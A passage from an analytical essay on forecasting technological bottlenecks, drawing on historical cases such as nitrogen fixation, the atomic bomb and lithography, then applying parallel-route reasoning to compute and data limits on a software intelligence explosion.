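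Analysts can also assume too much dependence. In some NRC models, equipment in different reactors at the same site was treated as being as closely linked as equipment within a single reactor. NRC staff reviewed 341 common-cause events and found that only about 10% involved similar components in more than one reactor. They now advise analysts to multiply the estimates for links between reactors by 0.1 until better estimates are available. A forecaster who has just thought of a vivid common cause should likewise ask which routes would survive it.

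### Routes that people try only after others fail

In all three models, the failure of one route lowers the chance that the others will succeed. Sometimes failure raises that chance instead, because people turn to a second route only when the first disappoints them. Suppose a company gives its favourite method a 40% chance of success. If that method fails, the company will fund another, which will then have a 50% chance. If the favourite succeeds, nobody will pursue the alternative.

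The alternative's overall chance of success is 60% × 50%, or 30%. The two methods can't both succeed, so the chance that one of them does is 40% + 30%, or 70%. A forecaster who treated the 40% and 30% as independent would get 58%, which is too low because the favourite's failure raises the alternative's chance from 30% to 50%.

When one method fails, the failure can bring money to the alternative, but it can also suggest that the whole problem is hard. If the first method has a 40% chance of working, and the evidence of difficulty from its failure would lower the funded alternative's chance from 50% to 25%, the chance that at least one method works is 40% + 60% × 25%, or 55%. To include both effects, the forecaster should estimate the alternative's chance by imagining that the first method has failed and asking who would then fund the second and how well it would probably work.

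A deadline can remove much of the benefit of having an alternative route. If the company doesn't give up on its favourite route until 2035, and the forecast is about success by 2040, the alternative has only five years to work.

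## Bottlenecks in earlier technologies and the routes tried around them

People who expect AI to overcome its obstacles often cite history, because engineers have found ways around many limits that once looked final. The cases below include four bottlenecks that people overcame and three that have held for decades or eased only slightly. They help explain why routes succeed or fail together, but they are a poor guide to how often bottlenecks are overcome on time.

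### Fixed nitrogen

In his 1898 *Address of the President before the British Association*, the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat. He calculated that if every wheat-growing country planted all its suitable land, the extra harvest would feed the growing population only until 1931. To produce enough on the existing land, farmers would have to raise the average yield from 12.7 to 20 bushels an acre.

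That would take nitrogen in a "fixed" form that plants can absorb, such as ammonia or nitrate. Crookes estimated that farmers would need another 12 million tons of sodium nitrate a year, about ten times what the world then used. Most of the world's supply came from deposits in a Chilean desert, which he thought would last no more than four years at that rate.

Crookes saw little hope in most of the other sources. Gasworks produced too little ammonia, the guano deposits were nearly gone, and nobody had a universal method for turning sewage into fertiliser. Bacteria on clover roots fix nitrogen from the air, but land turns barren if it is planted with clover too often. His solution was the electric arc, which makes the nitrogen and oxygen in air burn together. From a small experiment by the physicist Lord Rayleigh, he estimated that hydroelectric power from Niagara could make nitrate for £5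 a ton, compared with £7 10s for Chilean nitrate.

Two Americans tried the arc at Niagara, but their equipment soon broke down and they had given up by 1904, according to *1900 on the brink of famine*, a history by Hydro, the Norwegian company that made the method profitable. *Nitrogen*, a 1920 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, explains that electricity in Norway cost about a third of the lowest price at Niagara. By 1920 the arc process had two rivals. In the cyanamide process, announced in 1903, hot calcium carbide absorbs nitrogen. In the Haber-Bosch process, which the German company BASF began running commercially in 1913, nitrogen and hydrogen combine into ammonia over a catalyst at high pressure.

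Child, in *Recent Progress in Nitrogen Fixation*, compared the three in 1925.

| Process | Electricity per ton of nitrogen | Share of all nitrogen fixed from air |
|---|---|---|
| Electric arc | 68,000 kWh | 7.3% |
| Cyanamide | 15,000 kWh | 28.2% |
| Ammonia synthesis, hydrogen from electricity | 20,000 kWh | 2.0% |
| Ammonia synthesis, hydrogen from coal and steam | 4,000 kWh | 62.5% |

Crookes was right that a route existed, but he picked the wrong one, the electric arc. His figures imply about 84,000 kWh per ton of nitrogen, so a quarter of a century of engineering had cut the arc's energy use per ton by only a fifth. He wrote that Niagara alone could power the production of all 12 million tons of nitrate. By his own figures, this would take about 19 million kilowatts of continuous power, roughly four times the capacity of the power stations there today. Ammonia synthesis, which he didn't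 discuss, avoided the problem because its hydrogen could come from coal.

A good process was ready 15 years after the warning and 18 years before the deadline. But the bottleneck may have been less severe than Crookes thought. He had accepted estimates that Chile's nitrate would last 20 to 50 years at the existing rate of use, whereas a 1913 report to the Chilean government said there was no fear of exhaustion for 200 years. *Nitrogen* warns that such estimates varied greatly. Even in the mid-1920s, factories that fixed nitrogen from the air supplied less than half of the world's total, so the new processes were not the only reason a famine was avoided.

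Even a proven route can take a long time to copy. During the First World War, the US government tried to copy two methods that already worked in Europe. It spent about $13 million on a plant using a modified Haber process, but officials lacked confidence in it, so they spent another $70 million on a cyanamide plant as a hedge. The first plant never ran satisfactorily, and the second produced almost nothing before the war ended.

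### Fissile material for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it is extremely laborious. Plutonium is easier to separate, but making it requires a reactor. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, draws these requirements as a diagram of ANDs and ORs, like a fault tree for success.

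In May 1942 the project's leaders were considering five methods, each of which they expected to cost about $100 million. James Conant, a chemist and one of those leaders, thought all five looked equally promising and feared that dropping some would mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". His fear was reasonable, since the ranking of the methods by how promising they seemed changed several times between 1940 and 1943 (Scherer 2011, *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*).

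That November the leaders cancelled the centrifuge and sent three other methods straight to full-scale construction without pilot plants, according to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). These were the plutonium reactor, gaseous diffusion (which forces uranium gas through porous barriers) and electromagnetic separation (which sorts charged atoms with magnets).

By the spring of 1944 the Manhattan Project was stuck. Neither uranium method had reached the necessary enrichment, according to *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011). Plutonium was on its way, but it turned out to be too unstable for the planned bomb, which would fire one piece of material into another like a gun, and the project had no workable alternative design.

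The project's leaders got around the bottleneck by using rival enrichment methods in sequence. A physicist working for the Navy had been developing thermal diffusion, which the project had earlier passed over as unpromising. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but in June 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory, suggested using its product to feed the other plants. Contractors had 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental unit. By 1945 uranium was passing from thermal diffusion to gaseous diffusion to electromagnetic separation.

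A forecaster in early 1944 who asked whether either uranium method would be enough by itself would have been too pessimistic. Counting thermal diffusion as a separate route to a bomb would also have been wrong because, as Ord points out, it couldn't enrich uranium to weapons grade alone.

According to the Department of Energy's history, both uranium plants were delayed by repeated shutdowns and endless troubleshooting because of the decision to skip pilot plants. The plutonium programme skipped that stage too, but its main scientific uncertainties were different. Physicists knew uranium-235 fairly well, and the difficulty was separating it. Plutonium was easy to separate, but they knew almost nothing about it. The laboratory made plutonium work in a bomb with a new design that used explosives to crush it inwards. Ord writes that the first bombs of each type were finished within three days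 of each other.

The forecast of the date was surprisingly accurate. In December 1942 the project's scientific head, Vannevar Bush, told President Roosevelt that bombs were possible in the first half of 1945, and the first test took place on 16 July that year.

The centrifuge might also have worked. Ord reports that small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States perfected it after the war, using engineering techniques that had existed all along, and that it became about 50 times more efficient than the alternatives. In his view, the wartime teams settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted it. The centrifuge's cancellation was evidence that this design would not be ready in time, but much weaker evidence that centrifuges could not work at all.

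### Nelson's analysis of parallel research

Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, later asked when it is worth running several projects at once. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel projects when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

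Scherer describes the example Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter, and each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. A prototype has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor and needs $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds n prototypes and finishes a good one if it has one. If the designs are independent, the chance that all are poor is 0.6ⁿ, which gives

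Expected cost = 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ million dollars

Expected time = 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ months

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month of delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| Four at once | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4m | 65.7 months | $146.1m |

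Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because with a second the Air Force can often avoid finishing a poor design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three prototypes is best.

The last row reflects Scherer's objection that Nelson compared parallel projects only with a single project, and ignored the option of building a second prototype if the first disappoints. Trying up to three in turn is the cheapest plan in the table and also the slowest. It is better than trying three at once if a month's delay costs less than about $540,000. Parallel work therefore mainly saves time. A forecast with a close deadline should give much more weight to routes that people are already pursuing than to routes they could turn to later.

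Nelson's result also depends on the designs being independent. Suppose each prototype has a 70% chance of being good if the underlying theory is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong, with even odds on the theory. Each still has a 40% chance overall. But two prototypes now cost $92.5 million on average, so the second no longer saves enough money to cover its own cost, leaving aside the value of time. If each month of delay is valued at $1 million, the best number of prototypes falls from three to two.

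When each route is unlikely to work, a project may need dozens of them. Scherer calculated the cheapest way to reach a 95% chance of success within six periods if each attempt has an independent 5% chance. The project would start 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 attempts in successive periods, stopping after a success. If all the early attempts failed, it would make 60 in total. The chance of success would be lower than 95% if the attempts shared a false assumption.

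Lenfle adds that this kind of analysis treats the routes as a fixed list from which the manager picks a winner. The Manhattan Project's leaders added a route halfway through and combined it with two others. This gives forecasters a reason to assign some probability to routes nobody has listed yet, although one famous success isn't enough to estimate how much.

### Printing smaller chips

Chip makers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. In the late 1990s engineers doubted that light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) could print features much below 100 nm. According to Nanowerk (2014), they expected extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), at 13.5 nm, to take over around 2005 or 2006, and hoped that 157 nm light could be used until then. Derbyshire (1999), in *SPIE Microlithography '99*, reported that 157 nm had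 emerged as the most likely successor.

Lithography at 157 nm never became the standard. Its lenses required calcium fluoride, which was hard to obtain in high enough quality, and nobody had fully developed an affordable film to keep dust off the masks. Intel dropped the technology in May 2003. By then, toolmakers had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, according to estimates in *The 157-nm Good/Bad News from Intel* (2003).

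In January 2004 industry leaders considered seven main contenders and chose immersion lithography. It keeps the existing method's 193 nm light and adds a thin layer of water between the lens and the silicon, which sharpens the image. IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography Shootout Leaves One Technology Standing* (2004) calls this the conservative choice, because it changed the manufacturing process much less than the alternatives would have.

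The semiconductor industry's own forecasters still underestimated optical lithography. In ITRS's *Lithography* (2003), a chapter of the international semiconductor roadmap, they predicted that optical methods would last through the 45 nm generation but not reach 32 nm. Manufacturers later printed features of about 20 nm with 193 nm light by combining immersion with other techniques, including printing a layer in several passes. *Next-generation lithography* notes that the extra steps added to the cost.

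EUV did eventually work, but mass production began only in 2018. In August 2004, Intel had said it was making progress towards using EUV in manufacturing in 2009. According to the trade blog SemiWiki, the forecast made in 2003 was for 2009, the one in 2005 was for 2011, and the one in 2006 was for 2013, so each put EUV six or seven years away.

The proposed replacements relied on different physics. EUV used very short wavelengths, electron projection used beams of electrons, and imprint lithography stamped the pattern mechanically. But according to the roadmap, they all required radically different masks, new ways to inspect them and largely new infrastructure, and none could use the usual protective film. A forecaster who treated them as independent routes to mass production by 2009 would have missed these shared problems, most of which immersion avoided.

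### Covid-19 vaccines

Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. Anthony Fauci, the American government's best-known infectious disease expert, had predicted that a vaccine would take 12 to 18 months, and many people thought that was optimistic. The mumps vaccine, often cited as the previous record, took about four years in the 1960s.

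The American programme backed six candidates, two on each of three platforms. Two vaccines delivered genetic instructions as messenger RNA, two used a harmless virus to carry them, and two contained a viral protein made in advance. At least one regulator eventually authorised each of the six, the last in late 2022. Chinese companies also succeeded with an older method that uses killed virus.

Other Covid-19 vaccine candidates failed. Merck abandoned two in January 2021 because they produced weak immune responses. The German company CureVac's first RNA vaccine was only about 48% effective, even though two other RNA vaccines had worked very well, so a platform's success didn't guarantee that every vaccine built on it would work.

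The platforms were also less independent than they looked, because nearly all the leading vaccines trained the immune system to attack the same "spike" protein. If that protein had been a poor target, most of them would have failed together. It turned out to be a good target, as research on related coronaviruses had suggested.

### Where many routes have fallen short

In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. No HIV vaccine had been approved by December 2026. Researchers have tried viral proteins, harmless carrier viruses and combinations of the two. In 2009 the most encouraging large trial, in Thailand, reported 31% fewer infections among vaccinated people, but an adapted version of the vaccine gave no protection in a follow-up trial in South Africa, which was stopped in 2020. Two more large trials, which tested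 a different vaccine design, failed in 2021 and 2023.

These approaches all face the same difficulties. The virus mutates very quickly and hides inside the DNA of the cells it infects. People almost never clear it naturally, so vaccine designers had no common form of natural immunity to copy, whereas they did for Covid-19.

Other routes have done much better at preventing HIV. Daily pills that block infection have been available since 2012, and in 2025 American regulators approved lenacapavir, an injection given every six months. In one trial, none of the more than 2,000 women who received it became infected. A forecast of a good way to prevent HIV could come true by more routes than a forecast of an HIV vaccine.

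Drugs for Alzheimer's disease have a narrower common cause of failure. Since the early 1990s, many researchers have believed that a build-up of the protein amyloid starts the disease. Companies tried vaccinating patients against amyloid, blocking the enzymes that produce it, and clearing it with antibodies. A vaccine trial stopped in 2002 after some patients developed brain inflammation, several enzyme blockers failed or made patients worse, and two prominent antibodies failed large trials in 2012.

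Two later antibodies have had modest success. Lecanemab, which won full American approval in 2023, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months, and donanemab was approved in 2024. Both can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain, and neither stops the disease, so the bottleneck has been overcome only if the goal was a drug that helps somewhat rather than one that halts the illness. All the approaches relied on amyloid being a good target, and most trials enrolled people who already had symptoms, by which time removing amyloid may have been too late to help much.

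People have waited longest for fusion power. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades. Researchers have since tried confining the fuel in magnetic fields of several shapes and crushing pellets of it with lasers. In December 2022 an American laser laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. ITER, a huge international reactor once due to start in 2016, is now scheduled to begin research in 2034. As of December 2026 no fusion plant sells electricity.

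Many fusion designs share difficulties, such as keeping the fuel hot and contained, finding materials that survive the radiation, and competing with cheaper electricity. A design that solves the first problem can still fail at the others. Each large experiment also costs billions and takes a decade or more, so researchers learn slowly from their mistakes.

### How remembered cases mislead

Four successes and three disappointments don't imply that people get past 57% of bottlenecks, because these are famous examples, and people remember solved problems more easily since they use the solutions. Suppose that engineers get past half of 100 bottlenecks, and that writers later recall 80% of the solved ones but only 20% of the rest. Of the 50 examples the writers recall, 40, or 80%, will be successes.

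Abandoned goals are particularly easy to forget. Historians would still write about nitrogen fixation if nobody had found a better way to do it, because people would have gone hungry. But few people would remember a failed way to make chips if an ordinary method had kept improving.

People also tend to count routes after learning which ones worked. A list of nitrogen routes written today would include ammonia synthesis, but Crookes's address did not. Histories of the bomb list thermal diffusion among the enrichment methods, although the project had passed it over in 1942. A fair test would use the routes that experts listed beforehand, with the probabilities they gave.

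The question of timing makes a large difference. The table compares some prominent early forecasts and deadlines with what happened.

| Goal | Forecast or deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New source of fixed nitrogen | Needed by 1931 | Commercial ammonia synthesis in 1913 |
| Atomic bomb | First half of 1945 | First test in July 1945 |
| EUV lithography | 2005 or 2006 | Mass production from 2018 |
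| Covid-19 vaccine | 12 to 18 months | About 11 months |
| HIV vaccine | Ready for testing by about 1986 | None approved by December 2026 |
| Controlled fusion energy | By about 1975 | No plant selling electricity by December 2026 |

People eventually found a way in four of the cases here, but only nitrogen and Covid-19 were clearly on time, and the bomb was two weeks late. A route with a steady 5% chance of succeeding each year has only a 23% chance of working within 5 years, but 64% within 20 years and 92% within 50. History can therefore support confidence that people will eventually overcome a bottleneck while offering little support for a forecast that they will do so soon.

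### What went with success

The speed of feedback clearly separates some of the cases. During the pandemic, so many people were catching Covid-19 that trials with tens of thousands of volunteers produced clear results within months. Alzheimer's trials have to follow patients for a year or more, and a fusion team may wait a decade for its next machine. The bomb is a partial exception because its builders didn't wait for feedback, but started building the factories before the research was finished and accepted the expense of mistakes.

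Proof that a solution exists is useful when it covers the hard part of the problem. Most people recovered from Covid-19, which showed that the immune system could defeat the virus, while there was no such evidence for HIV. Nitrogen-fixing bacteria and Rayleigh's experiment showed that nitrogen could be fixed. But the Sun and the hydrogen bomb prove only that fusion releases energy. They don't show that anyone can build a fusion power station at a competitive price.

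Money clearly mattered for the atomic bomb. Ord observes that all five major powers of the Second World War attempted one, which is close to a natural experiment. Only the United States succeeded during the war. It spent about $15 million in its first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three, and had achieved little before the larger budget arrived. Money has been less decisive elsewhere. Companies and governments have spent billions on HIV vaccines and amyloid drugs, while small teams perfected the centrifuge after a vast project had given up on it. A large budget can fund more routes without making them independent of one another.

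Trying routes based on different principles is most valuable when people doubt the assumption that the existing routes share. It helped with nitrogen, where the best process did not need the enormous amounts of electricity that the arc process did, and with the bomb, where uranium and plutonium had different weaknesses. Amyloid drugs show the danger of using different methods to test one idea. But the Covid-19 vaccines mostly shared a target and still succeeded, and immersion lithography won because it stayed close to what manufacturers already used.

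Seven hand-picked cases can't show which of these features matters most, since several usually occur together. Covid-19 vaccine development, for example, had fast feedback, evidence of natural immunity, plenty of money and years of earlier research, and there is no way to test how it would have gone without one of them.

### Base rates for technology forecasts

A better guide would be a large set of forecasts recorded in advance. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel assess the list in 2002, and the panel judged that fewer than half had arrived on time. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright attributed the difference to long, steady falls in the cost of computing.

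This result is a good reason to be cautious about the words "very likely", but it gives only a rough base rate. The same two people made all 100 forecasts, so their errors were probably correlated, and the panel had to interpret vague descriptions. Each forecast also covers a whole innovation, which may have faced several serious bottlenecks or none.

Medicine has better records for individual routes. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If candidates were independent, 22 of them would give a 90% chance of at least one approval. Applying that calculation to drugs based on the amyloid hypothesis would have greatly overestimated their chances, because they all depended on the same doubtful idea and the average for all drugs doesn't account for such dependence within a group.

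Old semiconductor roadmaps could provide something closer to a base rate for how often bottlenecks are overcome. The 2003 edition sets numerical targets for most years up to 2018 and marks whether manufacturers already knew how to meet them, including many for which "manufacturable solutions are NOT known". Researchers could count how many of those targets the industry met on time, late or never, without relying on anyone's memory of the successes. The semiconductor industry has an unusually long record of progress, though, so the resulting rate would probably be too optimistic for vaccines or fusion.

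## Limits on data and compute in AI, and the routes around them

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster while the stock of chips stays the same. Sceptics object that testing ideas takes computing power (compute), so a million brilliant AI researchers would soon be waiting for the same chips. Tom Davidson gave seven replies to this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He ordered them roughly from least to most important, and the last is a many-routes argument that a shortage of compute stops progress only if it blocks every way of improving AI.

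### How fixed compute can limit progress

Davidson states the objection with a formula that economists use to describe production:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, and L is research labour, human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight a sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and r sets how easily one can replace the other. If r is 1, they are perfect substitutes. The further r falls below zero, the more they resemble left and right shoes, which are useful only in pairs.

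When r is negative, L^r shrinks as labour grows. With a million times today's labour and an r of −0.2, it is about 0.06. As labour grows without limit, the labour term approaches zero and the pace approaches (aK^r)^(1/r), or a^(1/r) × K. More or better AI researchers cannot raise the pace above this ceiling. If a is 0.5 and compute stays at 1, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace, when r is −0.2, and 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's pace, when r is −0.4.

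The table shows the pace of progress, relative to today's, as labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| r | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Economists' estimates of r in other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between roughly 2 and 100. The research group Epoch AI had cited an estimate of about −0.4 for American manufacturing and argued that, with a value like that, a software explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold.

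Davidson treats *a* as less important than *r* and sets *a* at 0.5 throughout, but the ceiling is very sensitive to *a*. When *r* is −0.2, lowering *a* to 0.3 raises the ceiling from 32 to about 410, and raising *a* to 0.7 lowers it to 6. So two people who agree on *r* could still disagree about whether compute is a serious limit.

### One good route is enough

In reply, Davidson gives several reasons not to apply an r measured in factories to AI research. The factory estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever has become abundant. Fast-thinking AI systems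 might make such changes in days or weeks.

Another reply is that compute matters because researchers need it to run experiments, and each experiment can come to need less of it. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those nearly as big as the largest training runs, and better algorithms don't make more of those possible. Davidson responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world could run fewer of these large experiments than ten years earlier, yet algorithms kept improving.

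The many-routes argument is a more basic objection to the formula, in which a negative r makes research only as strong as its weakest input. Davidson suggests thinking instead about the "strongest link". Developers might learn from small experiments, design much better ones, build better software around existing models, or have AI produce its own training data. Each route has its own r, and developers will use the route with the best one.

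Suppose the usual way of doing research has an r of −0.4, while another way relies more on thought and has an r of −0.1. With unlimited labour, switching to the second raises the ceiling on the pace of research from 5.7 to 1,024. But a method that developers neglect today probably works less well today. If the second method starts out a tenth as productive, its ceiling is still about 102, but it does worse than the usual method until labour has grown about 48,000-fold. At 1,000 times today's labour, it gives a pace of 1.8, compared with 4.9 for the usual method. A route that needs less compute can therefore raise the eventual limit without helping much early on.

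The routes also share more resources than a list of them would suggest. AI researchers run on chips, so "unlimited labour" also requires compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour and data. A company could move half its chips from experiments to running AI researchers, but that would halve K and therefore the ceiling.

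*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a similar list of ways around the compute bottleneck, including extrapolation from small experiments. It also notes that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a large improvement when training uses a lot of compute but only a small one when it uses little. This makes extrapolation look less reliable, because researchers who tested such an idea only in small experiments might wrongly discard it.

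Davidson's conclusion is more cautious than "one route is enough" might suggest. He thinks r is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10–40% chance that, without more hardware, AI companies will gain the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. He also says that values of r in his range make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table doesn't quite support this, because at 1,000 times today's labour the pace is already 10 if r is −0.2 and 32 if r is 0.

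By November 2026 there was some evidence from AI research itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts an estimate that extra labour, much of it from AI, has already roughly doubled the pace of progress. He concludes that this rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but not the more plausible view that compute will become a limit later. This is consistent with the formula, since an r of −1 caps progress at twice its starting pace, while an r of −0.4 would still allow the doubled pace to nearly triple. However, companies were also adding chips while labour grew, which weakens the inference.

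### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure substitution in AI research directly. They collected 27 company-years of data from 2014 to 2024 on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

They estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r), which measures how much more compute per researcher a company uses when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes and there is no ceiling. If σ is below 1, r is negative, the two are complements and there is a ceiling.

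Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, at 2.58 when they counted raw compute, which makes labour an excellent substitute. When they counted experiments near the size of the largest models, they got −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

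The same purchases can support both answers. In a made-up case, compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. Measured in raw compute, σ is 2, because the quantity rose by the square of the price change. But if the largest models have also become 100 times bigger, the company can run only the same number of full-size experiments per researcher as before, and each costs ten times as much relative to wages. Measured in full-size experiments, σ is zero, because the company hasn't replaced any of them with labour.

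Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right. The data are also too rough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. They admit that this amounts to holding the number of full-size experiments constant, and that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which helps explain why that regression fits 98% of the variation and leaves so little for prices to explain.

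The first estimate isn't secure either. Whitfill and Wu report similar results in all their checks, but their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. A value below 1 would make the inputs complements, although the margin of error includes 1. If 0.89 were exactly right, r would be about −0.12 and, with a = 0.5, the ceiling would be about 325.

In their model, a number, x, measures how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test a thousandth of the size of the largest training run is just as informative, x is 1,000. A constant x makes no difference to whether progress explodes, because the largest runs keep growing and the small tests have to grow with them. Small experiments are therefore a way around the compute bottleneck only if AI keeps getting better at learning from them, and the two sides should be arguing about whether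 it will.

### Routes around a shortage of data

Forethought's later essay on data distinguishes three kinds of shortage. Developers might need more of the data they already have (quantity), better examples of the same skills (quality) or examples of skills missing from their data (coverage).

The essay argues that the quantity of data won't limit a software explosion, because better software gets the same ability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Improving the quality of data is harder. Developers now do this by filtering the internet, paying experts to demonstrate their work, and having AI rebuild software that people wrote. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to construct better examples itself, by thinking for a long time or by practising on tasks whose answers it can check.

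The essay describes a "paradigm tax" that comes from gaps in data coverage. Current models understand the transformer because people have written millions of articles and programs about it. When AI invents a successor, little will have been written about it, and AI learns poorly from a handful of papers. An AI that matches human researchers on existing methods might therefore fall behind them on the methods it has just invented.

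The author expects these problems to slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to become somewhat superhuman and one more month to become superintelligent. If losing human data makes every stage take 50% longer, the first stage takes six months and the second takes six weeks, so progress still accelerates. The argument works only if the slowdown is about the same at each stage. If the first stage took 50% longer and the second took six times as long, both would take six months and there would be no acceleration. The author argues that human data would be missing equally at every later stage, which is reasonable, but checking superhuman work might also get harder as the work gets further beyond what people can do.

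Most of these routes around the data bottleneck use compute. AI needs it to think for a long time about a single example, to practise on thousands of tasks, to write a new library for each new method, and to search for other paradigms. If the explosion has to happen on a fixed stock of chips, getting around the data bottleneck makes the compute bottleneck worse, so forecasters shouldn't treat the two as independent.

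On a closely related point, the essay concedes that some algorithms become useful only at a larger scale, so progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing, and that this "could very plausibly block" a software explosion. The essay classes this as a compute problem rather than a data problem, but that doesn't make an explosion any more likely.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, later argued that the effect is probably small. He imagines a company that trained its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The previous year's algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, so the company would report that its algorithms had become about three times as efficient. A fairer test would train the new algorithms with only the previous year's compute, 10²⁵ operations. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match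 the resulting model, the true gain is 2.5-fold. The bias is modest because the company measures progress every year, so only one year's growth in compute can inflate each result. But the numbers are invented, and Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress. He asks companies to publish the figures needed to resolve the question.

### Predicted limits from 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text to train on by 2026. In 2024 they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, partly because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be good training material. According to Forethought's data essay, a shortage of good internet text made progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been, but new techniques kept up the overall pace. One of these was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries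 tasks and developers reward it for success.

A second warning came in November 2024, when Reuters, Bloomberg and The Information reported that the leading companies were getting disappointing results from larger pretraining runs. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, said the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model, o1, that September. The company had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to work through a problem at length before answering.

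Two years later OpenAI published figures that largely confirm the reports about its own models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Researchers calculate it by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, so the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was then little improvement until GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4.

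The models became much more capable during those years anyway. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss can't show such gains because it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

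Then pretraining began to improve again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. An improvement of 0.1 that would have taken four and a half years at the old rate now takes about eight months. When loss reached about 0.76, OpenAI's models began solving one open mathematical problem after another.

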